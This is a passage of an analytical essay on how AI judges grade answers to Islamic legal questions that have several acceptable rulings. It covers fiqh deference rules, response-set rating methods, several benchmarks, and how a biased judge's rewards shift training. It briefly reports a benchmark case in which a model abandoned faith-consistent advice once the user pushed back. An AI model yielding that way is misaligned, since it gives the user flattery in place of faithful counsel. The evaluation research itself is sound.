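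The researchers then used the judge on GPT-5's answers to 264 questions from Reddit. When they rewrote the sensitive questions in neutral language, the share of answers that the judge marked as needing improvement fell from 77% to 65%. Two of the experts graded part of this collection and also saw an improvement, but only a slight one, so the judge may have exaggerated the effect.

### Certainty about a ruling and about the question

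*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes six types of failure. Each pairs a concept from Islamic legal theory with a known weakness of AI models and has its own evaluation criteria. The paper draws on features of fiqh including chains of transmission, the schools, and the grades of definitive and presumptive evidence.

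The grades of evidence have a counterpart in a model's confidence. Gaben and colleagues had models state how sure they were of their open-ended answers, from 0 to 100%. On questions without a passage, GPT-5.1's average confidence was about 25 points higher than its average score. But a jurist may be quite sure that the Shafi'i school prescribes the funeral prayer for an absent person, and equally sure that the question is open. A single percentage can't express both, so a better test would have the model give one figure for whether the school holds the view and another for whether qualified jurists may differ from it.

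### Grading all four schools with one judge

The experiment outlined earlier, with 50 Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists, would be expensive. A cheaper one would give the same AI judge equally well-argued answers from each school and see whether its marks differ. None of these works does this, although IslamicMMLU has 800 questions that would be a good start.

It could work like this:

1. Select 200 of the questions, leaving out any on which two schools' rulings are hard to tell apart. None of them should name a school, since a Shafi'i answer to a request for Hanafi law really is a mistake.
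2. Have a scholar from each school write a short argued answer, and edit the four to the same length and style. Other scholars, who don't know the purpose of the experiment, check that the arguments are equally good.
3. Add a fifth answer with a real error, for example one that attributes the Hanafi ruling to al-Shafi'i.
4. Have the judge grade the five answers separately, first without a reference, then with each school's reference in turn, and finally with all four references together.

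The results would mean different things in each condition:

| What the judge has | A good result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | The four correct answers get the same average mark, and the error gets less | One school's answers get higher marks |
| One school's reference | Correct answers from other schools still score well above the error | They get the same low mark as the error |
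| All four references | All four correct answers get full marks | Marks depend on which reference comes first |

Two hundred questions would be enough to find a moderate preference. Suppose the judge marks out of 5, and the difference between its marks for two schools' answers varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average difference then has a standard error of

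1 / √200 ≈ 0.07

so a preference of 0.2 points would stand out clearly. A preference of 0.1 would need about 800 questions. Small preferences are worth finding because training can magnify them, as in the funeral prayer example.

Step 2 is the hard part because the schools' evidence is not equally strong on every question, and a scholar who believes one answer is correct may think the better-supported ruling deserves the higher mark. The second condition avoids most of that dispute, because scholars who disagree about which ruling is true can still agree that a misattribution deserves a lower mark than a correct report. Gaben and colleagues could try this with the three judges they already have.

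## How a judge can grade when several answers are acceptable

In Islamic courts, a qadi who received a colleague's decision had to let it stand if it was a permissible answer to an open question, even if he would have ruled differently himself. This rule, that one ijtihad does not overturn another, is one of the 99 maxims that open the Ottoman Mecelle.

### When a later judge may reverse a ruling

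Jurists traced the rule to an inheritance case that came before the caliph 'Umar. A woman had left a husband, a mother, some half-brothers on her mother's side and some full brothers. The Qur'an gives fixed shares to the first three:

1/2 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1

Full brothers inherit whatever remains, so they got nothing. When a similar case came up later, the full brothers pointed out that they had the same mother as the half-brothers, and 'Umar let them share the third. Someone reminded him of his earlier ruling. He replied that the first case stood as he had decided it then, and the second as he decided it now. Hanafis and Hanbalis still follow the first ruling and give the full brothers nothing, while Malikis and Shafi'is follow the second and let them share.

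Al-Suyuti gave two reasons for the rule. The second ijtihad is no stronger than the first, and if it could cancel the first, a third could cancel the second and no ruling would ever be settled.

The rule has exceptions. According to al-Qarafi, a decision can be reversed if it contradicts a consensus, an explicit text, an obvious analogy or the general principles of the law. Khalil's handbook adds a procedure that depends on who made the decision. A new judge discards the rulings of an unjust predecessor, and those of an ignorant one who didn't consult scholars. If the ignorant judge did consult them, the new judge reviews his rulings and keeps the sound ones. He doesn't look for faults in the rulings of a just and learned judge. When he reverses a decision for contradicting decisive evidence, he must state the reason.

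Khalil's examples show that the exceptions could cover even well-established rules of another school. Hanafis let a neighbour buy the house next door ahead of an outside buyer, at the same price. Other Sunni schools generally give this right only to co-owners. Khalil lists a ruling in the neighbour's favour among those that a judge must reverse, although it follows established Hanafi law and some Malikis would have let it stand. A rule of deference therefore protects other schools only if the reviewer reads the exceptions narrowly.

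### The market inspector

The muhtasib was an official who patrolled markets and streets, checking weights and stopping public wrongdoing. He acted without waiting for anyone to bring a case, so jurists asked whether he could enforce his own opinion on people who followed a different one.

Al-Mawardi (died 1058), a Shafi'i jurist who wrote a manual of government, reports two views from his school on whether a muhtasib, or inspector, could enforce his own opinion where jurists disagreed. Al-Istakhri (died 940), who had been muhtasib of Baghdad, thought the inspector could, so he had to be a mujtahid. Others thought the inspector could act only on wrongs that all jurists recognise, so he didn't need to be a mujtahid but had to know which questions were settled.

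While in office, al-Istakhri closed the market for a plant used to make *nabidh*, a drink that some jurists of Kufa permitted. Al-Mawardi commented that anyone who considers the drink lawful would also consider the trade lawful. The traders lost their living over a disputed question because of who held the post.

Al-Ghazali sided with the restrictive view but qualified it. A Shafi'i may not stop a Hanafi from drinking a small amount of *nabidh* that doesn't intoxicate him. He may object to a fellow Shafi'i drinking it, because that man is breaking rules he accepts.

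### An AI judge as a reviewer

A mufti answers a question, while a reviewing qadi decides whether somebody else's answer can stand. An AI judge also starts with somebody else's answer, so its job is more like the qadi's. This comparison is an inference, but it implies that the judge should ask whether an answer falls outside what qualified jurists allow, not whether it matches the answer the judge would have given. Al-Ghazali's qualification also applies. If a model says it is giving the Shafi'i ruling, or the user asked for that ruling, the judge can hold the answer to Shafi'i law, as FiqhQA does.

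An AI judge's situation differs from a qadi's in two ways. A qadi hesitates to reverse a ruling partly out of respect for a qualified colleague, and a language model is not one. An AI judge has reason to respect the Shafi'i position on the funeral prayer, because Shafi'i jurists worked it out, but no reason to respect a new position that a model has made up. Al-Suyuti's concern about stability also mostly does not apply. A judge can fail a practice answer in training without disturbing anyone's affairs, because nobody has married or bought a house relying on it. His other reason still applies, since an AI judge's preference on an open question is no stronger than a school's.

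A reviewing qadi could also look at the claim, the testimony and the ruling, while an AI judge often sees only a question and a finished text. His appointment limited him to a place and sometimes to a school's doctrine, but developers can use one AI judge on questions from every country. People knew who he was, and the ruler could dismiss him. If an AI judge gives good Shafi'i answers failing grades for a year, only its developer can be held responsible, and the developer may not know it is happening.

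A qadi could let a decision stand, but test designers usually want a number or a winner. Requiring one can distort the verdicts of people as well as AI judges.

### Forced choice and response sets

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting ratings on questions where a rater may think several ratings are reasonable. In forced choice, the rater has to pick one option. With a response set, the rater marks every option they think is reasonable.

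Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Thirty think it is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 40 think either label is reasonable. Under forced choice, those 40 have to pick one label. If a quarter of them pick "toxic", that label loses 40 to 60. If three quarters do, it wins 60 to 40, even though nobody's opinion of the comment has changed. With response sets, where raters give every label they find reasonable, 70 people accept each label in both cases.

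The general formula, from *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the first version of the same paper, is

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought, E adds careless mistakes, F describes how raters pick one option from their set, and O is the final share of votes for each option. The example has no mistakes, so the share of "toxic" votes in the first case is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40.

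The researchers proved that votes alone can't determine θ unless the options cover every possible response set. For example, a 40–60 vote could come from the group above, or from 40 people who accept only "toxic" and 60 who accept only "not toxic". Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable, solves the problem for a yes-or-no question.

Forced choice distorts an AI judge's score most when people and the judge resolve borderline cases differently. Both may identify the same comments as borderline, but if people label those "not toxic" and the judge labels them "toxic", the judge will seem inaccurate. Another judge could interpret the comments less accurately and score higher because it happens to label borderline ones as people do.

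Guerdan and colleagues also used simulations to test how much the number of ratings matters. A single forced-choice rating led to a different decision than the whole population's ratings on 30% of items. Collecting one rating per item with a full set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as collecting three per item without the full set.

### The toxicity experiment

The first version tested this on real data, using five AI judges and a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual validation method picks the judge that most often matches the majority of human votes. The researchers then checked how often each judge would agree with people on which comments to block, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label.

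The collection contained only forced choices, so nobody knew the raters' response sets. The researchers assumed different values for β, the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The usual method picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet every time, but it was not always the best at matching people's blocking decisions:

| β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
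|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.3, the usual method picks a judge that scores 0.55 when another would have scored 0.84, which is 34.5% worse.

The size of this difference is somewhat suspect. Raising β can only turn comments from "not toxic" into "toxic". If Mistral Small's own decisions were the same in every row, its rise from 0.06 to 1.00 means that at least 94% of the comments changed to "toxic" and that it had called nearly all of them toxic from the start. A judge that flags almost everything wins easily once the assumptions make almost everything toxic. The evidence that β might be as high as 0.3 comes from the AI judges themselves. Two of the five showed values that high, and the other three were at 0.11 or below.

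The published version is better evidence because it covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. In it, the usual method picked judges up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller. Even where the gap is small, a forced vote doesn't show what else the voter would have accepted.

### Four experts and two judges

A panel with one expert from each Sunni school could be asked whether the funeral prayer for an absent person is prescribed. If asked for the correct answer, the Hanafi and Maliki experts would choose "not prescribed" and the Shafi'i and Hanbali experts would choose "prescribed". If asked which answers they would accept from a competent student, all four might mark both.

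Suppose a developer uses a test of 100 questions to choose between two AI judges. Each question has two answers to grade. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Forty of the questions are like the one about the funeral prayer, and on the other 60 the experts agree that one answer is right and the other wrong.

- Judge A always accepts the Hanafi answer to a disputed question and rejects the other. It gets six of the agreed questions wrong.
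- Judge B accepts both answers to a disputed question. If it has to pick one, it picks the Hanafi answer 20 times and the other answer 20 times. It gets three of the agreed questions wrong.

The result depends on how the developer collects the verdicts:

| What the experts and judges mark | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each, with ties going to the Hanafi answer | 94% | 77% |
| One answer each, with ties going to the Shafi'i answer | 54% | 77% |
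| Experts mark all acceptable answers, judges pick one | 94% | 97% |
| Both mark all acceptable answers | 74% | 97% |

In the first two rows, which judge wins depends on who breaks the experts' ties. In the third, Judge A looks almost as good as Judge B because each Hanafi answer it picks is acceptable. Only the last row, where the score covers all 200 answers, shows that Judge A rejects the other school's answers. So both the experts and the judge need to give response sets.

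With response sets, the developer must still decide how many experts have to accept an answer. If each of the four experts accepted only his own school's answer, each of the two answers would have two supporters. A rule requiring three would reject both, and a judge that failed every model would match the panel perfectly.

Accepting anything that one expert accepts would protect a position that only one school holds, but it would let in more mistakes. If each expert carelessly accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the four accepts it is

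1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If two experts must accept an answer, the chance that a wrong one gets through falls to about 5%, but a position held by a single school fails. The developer could avoid this by having two experts from each school and accepting an answer when both experts from any one school accept it. A wrong answer would then get through about 4% of the time.

Having AI models find the questions with more than one acceptable answer would be cheaper, but they may miss many of them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tried something similar with pairs of sentences, where the official answer is the sentence the test counts as grammatical. In one collection, human judges did not support the official answer for 5.5% of the pairs, but a panel of AI models that had to choose a sentence almost always chose the official answer and flagged only 1.7%. When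 the models rated each sentence separately, they found more of the doubtful pairs but also wrongly flagged more of the sound ones. Grammar is very different from fiqh, but a model that almost always agrees with the official answer would be equally unhelpful in finding a missing Shafi'i ruling.

### Tests that accept, avoid or collect different answers

Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) say that *SAHM*, their test of Arabic finance and Islamic commercial law, accepts any legitimate ruling. Its 2,000 test questions on fatwas come from 13 websites. An AI judge compares each written answer with one reference answer and gives up to 10 points: four for the ruling, two for its conditions, two for accuracy, and one each for clear Arabic and directness.

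The researchers report that in 289 of the 2,000 questions (14.4%), the reference answer mentions a disagreement between schools serious enough to change the ruling. Their breakdown by category covers only 275 of these disputes and 1,792 of the questions. The other 14 disputes and 208 questions are probably about endowments and two kinds of partnership, which the breakdown omits. Zakat, the yearly alms on wealth, accounts for 173 disputes, or 22% of the questions about it, compared with 8% for interest on loans.

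The true rate could be higher, because a fatwa may give one ruling without mentioning that others exist. For example, Hanafis say that a woman owes zakat on gold jewellery she wears, while the other three Sunni schools generally exempt it. Ibn Baz, whose website is one of the sources, also said zakat was due. If a reference answer gave only his ruling, the count would miss the dispute, and a model that correctly gave the majority view could lose the four points for the ruling and the two for accuracy.

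The rubric tells the judge to flag an answer that contradicts the reference or avoids a clear ruling. It doesn't include the promise to accept any legitimate ruling, so that promise depends on the reference listing the alternatives. A model that reports a real disagreement might also look evasive. Elbadry and colleagues checked 500 wrong answers by hand and concluded that the failures were real mistakes. But the reviewers compared each answer with the reference, and the sample also included accounting and business questions. A separate check of the 289 disputed questions would be more convincing.

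*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a more definite standard. Its 555 scenarios describe moral dilemmas faced by believers from seven religious traditions and by a secular comparison group. Each scenario comes with passages from the tradition's texts and the direction that good advice should take, and the AI judges must follow both. They score the advice from −1 to +1, once after the first answer and again after the user argues back.

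A fixed scoring direction shows when a model gives in. In one scenario, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a dying father whose other children favour assisted dying. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave advice in line with Catholic teaching and scored +1. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it switched to secular ethics and scored −1. Without a fixed direction, nobody could say whether the second answer was a failure or a reasonable change of perspective.

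The fixed direction works only where the tradition has one. For Protestants, the researchers checked the same questions against the texts of seven traditions and found identical practical advice on 78% of them. They built that part of the test from the shared answers, and dropped two more questions because a single answer would have misrepresented either mainline or evangelical Protestants. That was fair to both groups, but the test can't show how a model responds when a Protestant asks a question on which the two groups disagree. The Sunni scenarios are based on al-Nawawi's *Riyad al-Salihin*, a hadith collection mainly about character and conduct, on which the schools disagree less than they do on contract law.

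The Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies in Baltimore (ICJS) plans to collect different views. In August 2026, its director, Heather Miller Rubens, compared its approach to a multiple-choice test with "three and a half right answers". She wants 25 to 50 scholars and religious practitioners to grade answers to interfaith questions with a shared rubric. They would say whether each answer is accurate, and perhaps what it left out and how they would improve it. Their ratings could later help train an AI judge.

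This plan could record disagreements that the other two tests lose, but it has no results yet. If 50 experts were divided evenly among three religions, only about 17 Muslims would represent the Sunni schools and the Shia. The question about accuracy also allows only yes or no, so a Hanafi expert could not say that a Shafi'i answer is wrong but defensible. And if the institute averaged the ratings before training its judge, it would lose most of the disagreement it had collected.

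### Choosing between two acceptable answers

When an AI judge compares two acceptable answers, the simplest verdict is a tie, but ties can have different causes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when AI judges score responses one at a time, their scores bunch near the top of the scale and ties are very common. When the judges scored the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. Many of those ties therefore come from imprecise scoring and are weak evidence that the answers are equally good. A judge should record "both rulings are acceptable" separately from "I can't tell these apart".

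Two acceptable rulings can still come in answers of different quality. A reviewing qadi could examine whether his colleague had heard both parties and used qualified witnesses without asking which side he would have favoured. A judge could similarly pass or fail the ruling first and then score the rest of the answer. A rubric for the second step might give points for these things:

- **Attribution (4 points):** The answer says whose ruling it is, and that school really holds it.
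- **Reasoning (3 points):** The evidence is genuine, the quotations are accurate, and the conclusion follows by that school's method.
- **Conditions (2 points):** The answer mentions exceptions that could change what the user should do.
- **Fairness (1 point):** Anything it says about other schools is true, and it doesn't present a disputed ruling as the only one.

Suppose one answer says, "Funeral prayer for someone who died abroad isn't prescribed, because the Prophet never offered one." The ruling is acceptable, but the answer names no school, gets the history wrong and doesn't mention that the schools disagree. It might get 2 out of 10. Another says, "Shafi'is prescribe it because the Prophet prayed for the Negus, though Hanafis think that was special to him." It could get 9 or 10, even if the judge's reference answer is Hanafi. If a Hanafi answer of the same quality gets the same score,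 the right verdict is a tie.

A judge's preference for one school can most easily affect the grade again through the points for reasoning. A judge that favours Hanafi rulings may also rate Hanafi arguments as more convincing. This is less likely if the judge checks specific facts, such as whether a hadith says what the answer claims, than if it rates how persuasive the argument is. If every mention of another school earned points for fairness, models would add a survey of opinions to every reply, even when the user had asked for one school's ruling. The wording above deducts a point for a false or misleading statement and gives nothing extra for length.

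### When the verdict becomes a reward

A reviewing qadi could let a ruling stand without promoting it. An AI judge whose scores train a model can't.

Scoring quality separately reduces the effect of a preference between schools but doesn't remove it. The earlier example assumed eight equally well-written answers, so even a small preference had its full effect. Suppose instead that the answers vary in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each school, and that the judge scores Hanafi answers 0.05 higher on average. The standard deviation of the whole group is then about 0.103, and the average advantage of a Hanafi answer is

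0.025 / 0.103 ≈ +0.24

with −0.24 for a Shafi'i one. Most of the training now rewards quality, but over thousands of questions the small push could still add up.

Even a judge with no preference may not keep a model balanced. Suppose a model gives ten answers to the funeral question, of which six are Hanafi, two are Shafi'i and two contain real errors. The judge scores both schools' answers 1 and the errors 0, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and each error −2. In the simplest mathematical model of training, where each kind of answer has its own adjustable weight, the push on each kind also depends on how often the model gives it:

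push = share of answers × advantage

That is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for Hanafi answers, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for Shafi'i answers and 0.2 × (−2) = −0.40 for errors. After one large step, the shares change like this:

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 60% | 69.5% |
| Shafi'i | 20% | 19.0% |
| Error | 20% | 11.5% |

The Shafi'i answers have become slightly rarer, although the judge gave every one of them full marks. The Hanafi answers gained more than their share of what the errors lost because the model already gave them more often. The effect may be smaller in practice, since real models are more complicated and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A developer would have to count the answers from each school to detect it, because the judge's scores would not show it. Including questions that name a school would also help, because the model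 would have to keep giving Shafi'i answers to score well on them.

The score also leaves out the judge's reasons, which Khalil required a qadi to give when reversing a decision. Developers could keep them by making the judge record why it fails each answer, for example because the answer contains a false attribution or contradicts a decisive text or a consensus. SAHM's judge already fills in a similar form, though one of its grounds is contradicting the single reference answer. A Shafi'i scholar could then review every answer failed for contradicting a text and check whether Shafi'is read that text as the judge did.
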